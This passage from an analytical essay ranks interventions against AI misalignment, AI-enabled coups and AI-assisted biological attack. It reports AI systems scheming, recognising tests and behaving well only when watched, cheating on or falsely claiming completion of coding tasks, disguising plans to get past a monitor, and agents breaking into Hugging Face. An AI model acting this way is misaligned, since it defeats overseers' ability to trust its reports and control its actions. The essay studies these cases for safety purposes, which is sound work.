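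Another reader called logarithmic returns an "ignorance prior", meaning a starting assumption for someone who knows nothing about a problem's structure. When COVID-19 appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it. Even so, raising spending from $1 million to $2 million had no real chance of getting a vaccine to billions of people, whereas raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion did. When the rough cost of a solution is known, it is a better guide than the logarithmic formula.

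### When neglect is a bad sign

Critics of neglectedness go further and doubt that it should count in a problem's favour at all.

Their argument is strongest for problems where only a complete solution has any value. A vaccine that is 90% finished protects nobody, and a method for aligning AI systems might be similar if one remaining flaw were enough for a catastrophe. In such cases the early, easy steps have no value of their own, and every necessary dollar contributes equally. Neglect can even be a drawback, because a donor who puts $1 million into a $100 million project achieves nothing if nobody supplies the other $99 million. The same donation is worth a great deal if it completes the budget. Cotton-Barratt's threshold model partly resolves this objection, because when nobody knows the total cost, each doubling of spending has some chance of reaching it. The model doesn't help when the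 cost is roughly known and far beyond what anyone will pay. Similarly, some measures against biological attack work only in combination.

Neglect can also be a sign that other people have looked at a problem and seen little they could do. If every funder were well informed and had the same values, they would keep moving money to wherever it did most good until an extra dollar achieved the same in every field they supported. The fields with no money would be those where even the first dollar achieved less than that, so a newcomer who chose the most neglected field would do the least good. Real funders are less rational than this and disagree about values, so neglect is still some evidence that extra money would do more good in a field. That evidence is weaker when the funders know things the newcomer does not.

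80,000 Hours accepts that neglectedness is a good guide only if other people neglect the problem for bad reasons. Its main example is a difference in values. Someone who cares much more than most people about future generations should expect to find good opportunities that others have passed over. A problem may also be neglected because it is new, as concentration of power is. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) notes that researchers have analysed AI-enabled coups publicly and in depth only in the last few years. But the field may also be small because the people able to impose checks would lose some of their own power by doing so. In that case, more money will meet the same resistance.

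Sometimes a cause has no organisation to fund. A reader of Kwa's post had investigated adaptation to extreme heat as a cause for donors and found no organisations working on it, so a donor would first have to pay someone to start one.

Feng disputes the assumption of diminishing returns, arguing that progress usually follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again. Feng uses solar energy to show that much can remain to be done in a field that is not neglected. Renewable energy, mostly solar, attracted $386 billion of investment in the first half of 2025, yet solar supplies only about 7% of the world's electricity. The example is better evidence about deploying a technology than about research or advocacy. Solar panels got cheaper as factories built more of them, but publishing a paper on detecting deception does not lower the cost of the next one in the same way. The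 slow start of the curve does apply to AI risks, though, since a new field may need years of groundwork before extra money achieves much.

Crowded fields can contain neglected projects, as the title of Linsefors's *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* (2023) suggests. Suppose one approach within the $500 million field has received only $2 million, and doubling that funding would solve 0.1% of the problem. An extra $1 million for this approach would solve about 0.06%, four times the field's average. A field's neglectedness helps a ranker decide where to look first, but comparing interventions requires estimating what extra effort would achieve in each one.

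### Four links between effort and result

The chance of success leaves out additionality, which is the chance that the result would not have come about without this effort. Adding it gives a chain of four links, each of which assumes that the earlier ones have held:

> chance of making a difference = chance it works × chance of adoption × chance it survives × additionality

The hypothetical audit for secret loyalties had a 10% chance of success. If there is a 70% chance that somebody else would have produced the same audit in time, its additionality is 30% and its chance of making a difference is 3%.

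Additionality can overturn a ranking because the qualities that make companies adopt a method also encourage them to develop it themselves. This table uses invented figures to compare a grant for a tool that monitors AI agents with a grant for a way to verify an international treaty on AI.

| | Monitoring tool | Treaty verification |
|---|---|---|
| It works | 60% | 40% |
| The responsible actor adopts it | 90% | 20% |
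| It survives pressure | 90% | 80% |
| *Chance of success* | *49%* | *6%* |
| It would not have happened anyway | 10% | 80% |
| **Chance of making a difference** | **4.9%** | **5.1%** |

The tool is almost eight times as likely to succeed, but the two grants are about equally likely to make a difference.

Chains like this magnify consistent errors. Someone who overestimates every link by a quarter will get a product 2.4 times too high. Breaking a plan into steps can also make success look less likely than it is, if the ranker considers only one way of completing each step. Suppose a company has a 40% chance of adopting an audit voluntarily, and a regulator has a 30% chance of requiring it if the company refuses. The chance of adoption is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3, or 58%.

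If one group does not do a piece of research now, in most cases another group will probably do it later. Cotton-Barratt therefore compares what would happen with and without the extra investment. For research, the difference is mainly that results come sooner, and how much that matters depends on when the danger arrives. Suppose a grant means that a method is ready at the start of 2028 instead of 2030, and the systems it guards against are equally likely to arrive in any of the ten years from 2027 to 2036. They have a 20% chance of arriving in 2028 or 2029, when the method exists only because of the grant. The grant does not help if they arrive before 2028, because the method is not ready, or after 2029, because someone else would have supplied it by then.

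### Work that companies would do anyway

An argument from September 2026 implies that much safety work adds very little to what would have happened anyway. AI companies have commercial reasons to make their systems safer, because accidents damage their reputation and invite lawsuits and regulation. A company will therefore spend on safety until another dollar there earns it no more than another dollar spent on making its AI more capable. If a charity produces safety research that the company would have paid for, the company can spend the savings on capabilities, so the net effect could even be slightly harmful. The same applies to a researcher who takes a safety job that the company would otherwise have given to someone equally good.

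A related argument is that safety effort depends on public pressure. Visible failures make companies and governments more aware of danger, so they put more effort into safety. Visible failures then become less frequent, the pressure eases, and effort settles at whatever level seems adequate given the failures people have noticed. OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, for example, gave companies much stronger commercial reasons to invest in safety and security. Outside work that prevents such incidents may also prevent some of the safety effort they would have prompted.

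These mechanisms do not weaken every kind of work. Advocacy can change what the law requires of companies, and so how much they spend on safety. More money for advocacy may provoke technology companies to lobby more, but that would cost them money and might not cancel the whole effect. Companies have little commercial reason to fund research on verifying treaties or ambitious alignment research aimed at systems much more capable than today's, and such research does little to prevent the failures that keep companies alert.

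The argument shows how companies might respond but doesn't measure how much they do. Outside work is fully offset only if a company notices it, regards it as a substitute for its own work and cuts its own budget to match. If the company cut 70 cents for each outside dollar, additionality would still be 30%. Published research also reaches companies that would never have paid for it. Staff who care about preventing catastrophes may do the work better than colleagues who only need to satisfy customers, and may notice when a fix merely hides a problem.

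The claim that visible failures improve policy by creating public pressure is a stronger reason to fund work that companies neglect than to discourage precautions they are willing to take. If the claim is true, companies should perhaps hold back some safeguards while AI systems are still too weak to take over. But nobody knows when that period will end, and holding back safeguards for too long could do far more harm than the extra pressure would do good.

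Commercial incentives also affect the three risks differently. Companies lose customers when their AI agents misbehave, so some work on misalignment has commercial support. They have a similar reason to stop their models from helping terrorists, but little reason to pay for masks or wastewater monitoring. Their leaders have even less reason to fund work on limiting their own power. Work on such limits should therefore have high additionality but a low chance of adoption.

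### Preparing for early or late arrival

Diminishing returns seem to favour preparing for the possibility that advanced AI arrives soon. If a solution is needed early, there is less time to work on the problem, so each unit of work is a larger share of the total. The Future of Humanity Institute (2015) concluded that people should give early scenarios more weight than their probability and importance alone justify.

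Forethought qualifies this advice. It compares scenarios in which AI systems can do all AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and asks how much a person or funder could achieve in each. It sets aside how likely the scenarios are. The answer depends on the kind of work:

> value of reducing takeover risk = fall in the probability of takeover × value of the future if there is no takeover
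>
> value of improving the future = improvement in the future if there is no takeover × probability that there is none

The first formula mostly applies to work against misalignment, and the second to work against AI-enabled coups. In both formulas, success on one problem is worth more when the world is likely to handle the other.

If AI arrives early, fewer people will have worked on takeover risk and the risk is probably higher, so there is more of it to remove. Later arrival gives people time to train researchers and accumulate money and knowledge. Forethought adds that the value of avoiding a takeover also differs between scenarios. Its two authors each estimated the chances that humanity would go on to avoid extreme concentration of power and other catastrophes, that people with good enough values would have influence, and that society would reflect and bargain well. One author's estimates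 multiply to 0.21 for 2027 and 0.27 for 2035, and the other's to 0.044 and 0.068. The authors disagree widely about how good the future looks, but the comparison depends only on the ratio between each author's two figures. These ratios make avoiding a takeover worth about 30% to 50% more in the 2035 scenario, mainly because sudden early progress makes extreme concentration of power more likely.

Both authors gave 2045 a lower value than 2035, mainly because they expect China to have more influence by then and think power is more likely to become concentrated there. The paper reports gaps of 93% and 58%. The 93% figure seems to contain an arithmetic error, because the four probabilities behind it multiply to 0.157 for 2045, not the 0.14 in the paper. Correcting this would make the gap about 75%. Neither figure deserves much weight, because the authors call many of their inputs guesses and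 say that estimates made on another day could easily have put the early scenario first.

Forethought's conclusions depend on who is choosing as well as on the scenario. Researchers and policymakers who already know the field can start at once, and may be able to reduce takeover risk enough in the 2027 scenario to make up for the lower value of the future there. Funders have more leverage in scenarios closer to 2035, because new organisations take time to grow and experts take time to train. A slower transition might also allow funders to hire large numbers of human-level AI researchers. Forethought tentatively recommends that people trying to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups, focus on scenarios more than ten years away, where it thinks humanity is more likely to have avoided a takeover.

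The probability of each scenario can change the answer. Suppose there is a 10% chance of arrival by 2027 and a 30% chance of arrival around 2035, and avoiding a takeover is worth 40% more in the later case. To be equally valuable, effort aimed at the early scenario would have to reduce takeover risk by 4.2 times as many percentage points (3 × 1.4). Some work helps in both scenarios, since researchers trained for an early arrival can keep working if it does not come. Recruiting students or supporting candidates for junior political office helps only if there is time for their careers to develop.

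Biological attack doesn't fit this scheme well, because the danger can grow each year before AI systems automate research. Masks and monitoring would protect people during those years in any of the scenarios.

### How the chooser changes the estimate

An extra unit of effort on the same intervention can achieve very different amounts depending on who does the work. Skills mainly affect the chance that the work succeeds technically. 80,000 Hours says that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median, a spread as wide as Kwa's range for tractability. That figure compares different people in one field, but someone choosing a career needs to compare how well they would do in different fields. That difference may be much smaller, because a gifted researcher could be well above average in several.

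Access mainly affects adoption, but it can also reduce additionality. Suppose that an outside researcher and a company employee could each develop the same audit, with a 50% chance that it works and a 50% chance that it survives. The outsider has a 20% chance of getting the company to adopt it, and there is an 80% chance that nobody else would have done the work. The employee has a 60% chance of getting it adopted, but there is only a 30% chance that no colleague would have done it. The outsider's chance of making a difference is 4% and the employee's is 4.5%. An official might have little influence on whether the audit works but could write it into law, which would make it harder to abolish.

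A large budget changes R. In the two hypothetical fields, an extra $1 million did 25 times as much good in the neglected one. A funder with $100 million would raise that field's spending from $20 million to $120 million and solve about 13% of its problem, compared with 1.3% in the crowded field. The advantage falls to about tenfold because the money uses up the best opportunities. If the two problems are equally large, the funder should still put the whole $100 million into the neglected field, provided that it has organisations able to spend the money well. Even the last dollar there would do about four times as much good as the first dollar in the crowded field.

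## Interventions against misaligned AI

The best way to spend money or time on preventing misalignment depends on how hard it is to make powerful AI systems do what people intend, which nobody knows. The same research grant could be unnecessary if the problem is easy, decisive if it is hard but solvable, or useless if it is too hard to solve.

### The scale of alignment difficulty

*How difficult is AI Alignment?* divides the possible difficulty of alignment into ten levels, each defined by the technique that would be enough to align a powerful system.

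| Level | What would be enough |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training, as long as nobody gives the system a harmful goal |
| 2 | Human feedback: people rate the system's behaviour, and training rewards what they prefer |
| 3 | Human feedback plus feedback from AI systems that imitate human judgement, to cover unusual cases |
| 4 | Scalable oversight: methods for supervising work that people cannot check unaided |
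| 5 | Scalable oversight that AI research assistants have helped to improve |
| 6 | Oversight that also uses interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model |
| 7 | Contained experiments on dangerous systems, to learn how misalignment arises |
| 8 | A theory developed in advance, because experiments would come too late or be too dangerous |
| 9 | A replacement for deep learning, the method behind today's leading systems |
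| 10 | Nothing |

At levels 1 to 3, systems fail visibly. The article's example is an automated research system that tried to get around limits on its computing use and download unauthorized software. It did not try to hide this, and people noticed. Developers can fix such failures as they appear if progress is slow enough for them to keep up.

From level 4, good behaviour in training is no longer good evidence of alignment. The article describes an assistant that is accurate whenever someone can check its answers. But when its supervisors ask whether a new economic policy will raise the budget deficit, it tells them what they want to hear, because nobody will find out for years. At level 6, a system might run a factory's schedules perfectly until it finds a way to seize more computers. At level 7, it also resists training that would change its aims. From level 8, abilities grow so suddenly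 that methods proven on weaker systems fail on the next one, and developers may get only one attempt.

When the article appeared, soon after OpenAI's September 2024 report on its o1 models, nobody had seen a failure above level 3 outside an experiment. The closest case came from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. When Apollo told o1-preview to put a given goal above everything else, the model reasoned that it should choose whichever strategy would get it deployed, and pursue its goal afterwards. This shows that the model could reason this way under such an instruction, but it is weak evidence about what a model would do without one, or after a developer had applied every known precaution.

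The scale also covers what an aligned system has to do. In the article, alignment counts as solved only when people can trust AI systems with tasks that lower the overall risk, such as securing computer networks against any attacker. People who expect alignment to be hard usually think the necessary tasks are harder too, because they expect other developers to release misaligned systems that somebody must contain.

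AI companies tend to put most of their probability on the lower levels, and people who campaign for a pause put most of theirs on the highest. Some researchers think the lowest and highest levels are both more likely than the ones in between.

### Where extra research makes a difference

Suppose that solving alignment takes an amount of research D, and that the world will have done an amount R by the time somebody builds a system capable of taking over. An extra amount r then changes the outcome only if

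> R < D ≤ R + r

Extra research on misalignment helps most when the problem is moderately difficult, because existing work might then fall just short of solving it. If the problem is easier, existing researchers and companies will solve it anyway. If it is much harder, it will still be unsolved when the dangerous system arrives, even with the extra research. Delaying that system may then be worth more, because a long delay can allow far more additional research than any single grant can fund.

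The invented figures below compare two projects that cost the same. One funds alignment research. The other prepares for a long slowdown in AI development, making such a slowdown two percentage points more likely. The slowdown itself would lower the risk of takeover by 0.5 percentage points if alignment is easy, 10 if it is intermediate and 40 if it is hard.

| | Easy | Intermediate | Hard | Weighted average |
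|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of this difficulty | 50% | 40% | 10% | |
| Risk of takeover | 1% | 20% | 80% | 16.5% |
| Fall from extra research (points) | 0.02 | 1 | 0.1 | **0.42** |
| Fall from preparing a slowdown (points) | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.8 | **0.165** |

Research is about two and a half times as valuable as preparing a slowdown, and almost all of its value comes from the intermediate case. Half of the value of preparing a slowdown comes from the hard case, which has only a 10% probability. Preparing a slowdown would be better than research if the hard case had a probability above 27% and the intermediate case were correspondingly less likely.

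Some research could do harm if alignment is hard. Better training from human feedback makes AI systems more useful and better behaved on the surface, which could speed up development and hide the remaining problem. If the research in the table raised the risk by one point in the hard case, its average benefit would drop from 0.42 to 0.31. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* therefore advises people who expect alignment to be hard to consider working directly on methods for the higher difficulty levels, unless a simpler method is a necessary step towards them or nobody else would develop it.

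### The safety tax

The safety tax is the extra money, computing power or time a developer needs to build an AI system safely instead of as quickly and cheaply as possible, along with any loss in the system's performance. Companies will adopt a safety method without much persuasion if its tax is close to zero, but if the tax is high, adoption depends on regulation or on how far the developer is ahead of its competitors.

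In a race between AI companies, delay is often the most important drawback of safety work, and a company's lead limits how much delay it can accept without falling behind. Suppose that a new model takes ten months to develop. If safety work adds 10% to this, a company with a three-month lead is delayed by one month and stays ahead. If it adds 60%, the delay is six months, and the company will lose its lead unless its rivals slow down too. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) considers a case in which the leading company has between two and nine months to spend on safety work.

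The tax probably rises as systems grow stronger, because stronger systems may need methods from higher on the scale. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* predicts that the costs of developing a method and of verifying that it works will rise together. Benchmarks of truthfulness may be enough to check a system at the lower levels. At higher levels, developers might need long, realistic simulations combined with interpretability, and could still get a false result. Researchers also have few real examples of the higher-level failures, so they have to study them in simplified models. The article gives arguments for these claims but no measurements of the cost.

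Automation could lower the tax again. One reader of the article pointed out that feedback from AI systems is more complicated than human feedback alone but may take little more human effort, because the AI systems supply much of it. The reply was that the difficulty then moves to aligning those AI systems.

*We have promising alignment plans with low taxes* is more optimistic about the alignment tax, but concedes that having such plans might give people an excuse to develop AI at full speed, which would be disastrous if the plans failed. A low tax makes companies more likely to adopt a method, but it doesn't affect whether the method is sufficient.

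### Research on alignment training

Alignment training changes how a model behaves, for example by making it less likely to deceive people. AI agents can now do some of the research on this training. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned teams of five agents to fix ten failures in small models, one failure at a time. The failures included deception, power seeking, sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong) and reward hacking (exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). All the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, made by Anthropic, where Kirchner works and Chen was a fellow.

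Each agent consulted the research literature, proposed a method, and trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one specialised chip. A separate program then scored the model on three to five public benchmarks. For each benchmark, it calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

> gap closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

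The program combined these results using a geometric mean, which is zero if any of them is zero. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on the third therefore scored zero. The agents could see one another's results, and they kept trying for up to 48 hours. They could not copy behaviour from a stronger model, and the program disqualified any method that made the small model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

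For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers chose for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large and reduced nearly all the failures in simulated conversations designed to provoke them.

The researchers also paid 28 people, with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison was uneven because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have been lucky. The difference in cost is harder to dismiss, at about $4 an hour for an agent and $150 for a researcher. Giving agents a human idea to start from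 did not improve their results.

A further trial was closer to the most important case, where a weaker AI system helps to align its stronger successor. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, this version had an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. But the early version had already received some training relevant to alignment, and the score covered only the same ten failures. Opus 4.8 is also barely more capable than Sonnet 5, scoring 158 to Sonnet's 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability.

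These results reduce the value of paying people to fix failures that already have good benchmarks. If agents can find a fix for a few hundred dollars, companies will probably find it without outside help, so outside funding would add little. Good measurements are scarcer than fixes. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, their methods did not generalise, and for a failure with no benchmark, they would have nothing to optimise for.

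In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to show that the next one is safe. They argue that this could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even if no agent tries to sabotage it. The danger could come from tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people judge badly in consistent ways, such as deciding what a laboratory test implies about behaviour in the real world. If developers train agents to produce research that people approve of, the errors that remain will tend to be the ones people don't notice.

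Another such task is combining pieces of evidence that may share a flaw. Suppose five tests each have a 20% chance of missing a scheming model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. But if there is a 10% chance that the model can recognise all five as tests and behave well throughout, the chance that all five miss it is just over 1 in 10. A safety assessment that assumed independence could therefore understate the risk by a factor of about 300, even if it estimated each test's miss rate correctly.

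Agents already misreport their work when tasks are hard. Bowkis and colleagues cite companies' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, a monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, but some had disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so the low rate of detected cheating is weak evidence about agents that would. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the improvements survive extensive later training on other tasks, which any leading model would undergo.

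Research on training therefore has its largest payoff where agents are least able to do it. Bowkis and colleagues see two main options. One is to train AI systems on tasks that people can check and learn to predict how the systems will then behave on tasks that people can't. The other is to break the uncheckable tasks into checkable pieces. Both are unsolved problems and belong at the intermediate levels of the scale.

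### Tests for deception

Scheming means pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing something else. With a reliable test for it, developers could tell when their training had failed. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes a joint attempt with Apollo Research to measure scheming and train it away. The two organisations used covert actions as a measurable proxy for scheming, and defined them as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task.

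Researchers trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read a short set of principles and reason about it before acting. The first principle prohibits covert actions and strategic deception, and others require the model to report violations and to refuse a task if it cannot comply. The researchers then tested the models in more than 180 environments, which different people had built separately so that they would not resemble the training. The rate of covert actions fell about thirtyfold for both models, from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Some of the remaining failures were serious.

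The training worked much less well on conversations that resembled ordinary use of ChatGPT, where it reduced deception from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI measured the two reductions differently, so they aren't directly comparable, and it does not fully understand the gap between them.

One possible explanation is that the models knew when they were being tested. Covert actions increased when the researchers removed thoughts about being tested from the models' written reasoning, and decreased when they added such thoughts. The anti-scheming training had also made the models more likely to recognise a test, so part of the thirtyfold reduction may be due to models behaving well when they suspect they are being tested. Ordinary training for greater ability also increased this awareness, so the problem is likely to get worse in stronger models.

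A model's outward behaviour doesn't show whether it has stopped scheming or learned to hide it. Researchers could look for the difference in the written reasoning of o3 and o4-mini, but that method fails if a future model reasons in a form people can't read or learns to keep its plans out of the text. Chen and colleagues' study has a similar limitation. Its unseen benchmarks and simulated conversations show that a fix works beyond the tests used to develop it, but they can't show how a system would behave if it could recognise every test and had a reason to deceive.

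A test makes a model safer only if the developer acts on the result by retraining the model, restricting it or delaying its release. Better tests would also make most other interventions more effective. Automated researchers could optimise against them, outside evaluators could run them, and governments could use the results to decide when to slow development. The main obstacle is technical, because each new generation of models may recognise the tests that worked on the last. Adoption is a smaller obstacle, since companies already run such tests and they cost little compared with training a model.

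### Interpretability

Interpretability research tries to work out what a model is doing from its internal computations. Its potential payoff is large because it might detect a misaligned model that behaves perfectly. At level 6, the model does behave perfectly, so even flawless supervision of its behaviour is not enough.

Anthropic has described a process in which developers repeatedly audit a system while building it, using several methods at once, including interpretability. If they find signs of misalignment, they look for the cause, rewind the training to an earlier point and try again. They stop when the system appears to be well aligned, or change their plans if it keeps failing in the same way.

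How much safety auditing provides depends on how hard alignment is. Suppose that an audit always passes an aligned system and wrongly passes a misaligned one 10% of the time, and that developers keep making fresh attempts until one passes. If half of their attempts produce an aligned system, the one that passes has a 9% chance of being misaligned. If only one attempt in twenty does, that chance rises to 66%, even though the audit is just as accurate. Repeated failures are therefore evidence that the system that eventually passes is misaligned, but developers under pressure to release a product may be tempted to ignore them.

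Interpretability is technically harder than behavioural testing, and *How difficult is AI Alignment?* warns that even internal probes could give false security at the highest levels of alignment difficulty. Using probes in training is also risky, because penalising every internal sign of deception may produce a model that deceives without showing those signs. OpenAI gives the same warning about written reasoning, which is useful for detecting scheming only if developers do not train it to look innocent. A good interpretability method may therefore be worth more if developers use it only to check models.

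### Outside evaluation and disclosure

Outside evaluators can test a model without a commercial interest in passing it. Todd proposes an independent standards body that would test the latest models and publish the results. He also proposes stronger protection for whistleblowers and rules requiring companies to report certain capabilities. He particularly wants governments to know when AI systems begin to speed up AI development, so that no company can start that process in secret.

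The summer's break-in at Hugging Face shows why a developer's own monitoring may not be enough. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing. Monitoring deployed agents can limit the damage when training has failed, and companies have strong commercial reasons to do it. They have less reason to give outsiders access that could delay a product or embarrass them.

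How useful an evaluation is depends largely on how much access the evaluator has. In the scheming study, Apollo needed to read the models' hidden reasoning, which OpenAI allowed only during the project and with rate limits. An evaluator who saw only the final answers could not have determined how much the models were reacting to being tested.

Disclosure may also make it easier for companies to slow down together, because a company that would slow down if its rivals did needs to know whether they have. *Racing to Ruin*, a game-theory paper by researchers at MIT and Columbia, finds that rival AI companies could coordinate a slowdown if they have enough trust and transparency (summarised in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 468*).

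Outside evaluation is technically easier than interpretability and has high additionality, because companies are unlikely to pay for scrutiny they can't control. It is most likely to fail through low adoption or poor tests. If models can tell when they are being tested, an independent evaluator will publish falsely reassuring results, and people might trust those results more because the evaluator is independent.

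### Preparation for a coordinated slowdown

A slowdown gives researchers more time for the other interventions. Suppose 3,000 people work on alignment. If dangerous systems arrive a year later and everyone keeps working, the delay adds 3,000 person-years of work. Twenty people who spend a year preparing for a slowdown give up 20 person-years of direct research. They break even if they raise the chance of a one-year delay by 20 ÷ 3,000, or about 0.7 percentage points. This estimate treats every year of research as equally useful and assumes that safety research continues at full speed while the development of more capable systems slows.

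Todd thinks an extra year would be most valuable just as AI systems become able to accelerate their own development. He expects the resulting surge in ability to take 3 to 12 months by default, but would prefer to spread it over ten years. Researchers could then study more capable AI systems, and use their help, before facing systems they could not control.

Greenblatt's estimates suggest that political will could greatly reduce the risk of AI takeover. He puts the risk at 7% under Plan A, in which strong international cooperation provides ten years for safety work, and at 75% under Plan E, in which almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. On these figures, moving one percentage point of probability from Plan E to Plan A would lower the overall risk by 0.68 percentage points. The estimates are one researcher's judgement, and the gap between them reflects a decade of heavy investment in safety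 as well as the delay.

Despite that gap, Greenblatt recommends working mainly on Plans C and D. In Plan C, a leading company uses its short lead to work on safety. In Plan D, a small team inside a company does what it can with limited computing power and little support from the leadership. Plan A would lower the risk most, but extra effort may not make it much more likely.

The most detailed proposal for a slowdown is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The organisation presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), companies in several countries would develop AI slowly under a "verified slowdown" and be open about everything except the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Outside groups could then check what each company was doing.

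Readers of the announcement disagreed about whether such an agreement would last once signed. One argued that researchers might publish an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman system on modest hardware, which would make controls on large data centres useless. That reader would restrict the spread of AI research itself. Another replied that the plan already includes substantial measures to slow the development of algorithms. A third asked what would happen to a stricter deal if both governments learned of such an algorithm, since each could then run it in secret.

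How long a delay must be to help also depends on how hard alignment is. One critic suggested that people may be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the Moon, and wanted time to enhance human intelligence before anyone builds superintelligence. On that view, a one-year slowdown would help very little, and even ten years may be too short.

Adoption is the weakest part of any version. Experts quoted by Fortune believe that no company can credibly slow down alone, because less cautious rivals would gain ground. After the Hugging Face incident, AI companies wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that set the same rules for all of them, with checks on compliance. This is encouraging evidence that companies might accept such rules, though supporting a rule in principle is much easier than obeying it while a competitor catches up. Their response also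 suggests that an incident can create political will quickly, which is a reason to work out verification methods beforehand.

### An order for someone who cares only about misalignment

The table summarises the five interventions from the position of an outside funder.

| Intervention | Potential payoff | Main difficulty | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | High for failures that people cannot yet measure, low for the rest | People cannot check the most important results | Good for measurable failures in current models |
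| Tests for deception | High, because other interventions depend on them | Models learn to recognise tests | Good that test awareness distorts results, little on how to prevent it |
| Interpretability | High at level 6 | It may not work on stronger systems | Mainly theoretical arguments for its use against deception |
| Outside evaluation and disclosure | Moderate alone, higher with good tests | Companies control access | A few collaborations and one revealing incident |
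| Preparing a slowdown | Very high if alignment is hard | Governments and rivals must agree and comply | Expert judgement and game theory |

Tests for deception should probably come first. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that fixes are becoming easy once a good measurement exists, but OpenAI's suggest that the measurements are not good enough. Research on supervising tasks that people can't check should come a close second, because it addresses the same lack of good measurements during training.

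Preparing a slowdown comes next. It is the only one of the five that still has much value if alignment is very hard, and a small team could justify its work by changing the probability of a delay by less than a percentage point. Outside evaluation follows, because it becomes more valuable as the tests improve and verifying a slowdown would require it. Interpretability ranks just below because its chance of success is harder to judge. Training against failures that already have good benchmarks comes last for an outside funder, because companies can automate it and have reasons to pay for it.

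Several findings would change this order. If models learn to recognise every realistic test, interpretability should move to the top, because researchers could learn very little from behaviour. If methods that prevent deception in weaker models repeatedly fail in stronger ones, the hard levels become more likely, and preparing a slowdown could rank above all the research. If AI agents prove able to reliably do research that people cannot check, the case for spending on computing power for them would be stronger. The order also differs for safety researchers inside a leading company, who can run the tests on unreleased models and adopt a training method without persuading anyone outside. For them, better training may be more valuable than any preparation for an international agreement.

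## Interventions against AI-assisted biological attack

A biological attack has to get through several stages before it can kill large numbers of people, and defenders can try to stop it at any of them. In the early stages, their success depends partly on how much AI helps the attacker, but once the pathogen is spreading, AI's role in making it no longer matters.

### From intent to response

| Stage | What happens | Interventions |
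|---|---|---|
| Intent | Someone decides to cause mass harm | A credible threat of punishment |
| Knowledge | The attacker learns what to make and how | Safeguards in AI models, filtering of training data |
| Materials | The attacker obtains genetic material | Screening of DNA orders |
| Production | The attacker turns it into a working agent | Safeguards in AI models, because attackers may ask for help when something fails |
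| Release | The agent reaches its first victims | Cleaner indoor air |
| Spread | Victims infect other people | Wastewater sequencing, protective equipment, cleaner indoor air |
| Response | Doctors and governments try to end the outbreak | Rapid vaccines |

Safeguards are the refusals that developers train into a model and the separate filters that block dangerous questions and answers. Filtering the training data means removing the most dangerous biology from the text before a model learns from it, so that the model has less to reveal. Companies that make DNA to order do the screening. They compare each order with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, check the customer, and then fill, delay or reject the order, as ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* explains.

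*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes interventions that change what AI systems can do, or who can use them, from "adaptation", which reduces the harm from a given level of capability and access. Model safeguards and data filtering belong to the first group, and nearly everything else in the table is adaptation. The paper argues that the first group gets harder to sustain as AI gets cheaper. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models using more computing power than GPT-3 did. Attackers could get a capable model without safeguards if just one developer released it.

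Adaptation doesn't depend on what those developers decide. A respirator filters the air in the same way whether the virus came from an AI-assisted attack, an unassisted attack, a laboratory accident or an animal. Engineers can also test such defences against flu every winter, instead of waiting for an attack.

Someone who cares only about AI-assisted attack should not count the lives these defences save in natural pandemics. That benefit still affects their estimate, because it gives governments a second reason to pay for the defences. This makes adoption more likely, but also makes it more likely that governments would have paid without outside effort.

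### How much AI adds

If AI multiplies the risk of a successful attack by a factor u, even perfect safeguards can remove only the part that AI added:

> largest removable share = (u − 1) ÷ u

If AI doubles the risk, perfect safeguards remove half of it. If AI adds a tenth, they remove 9%.

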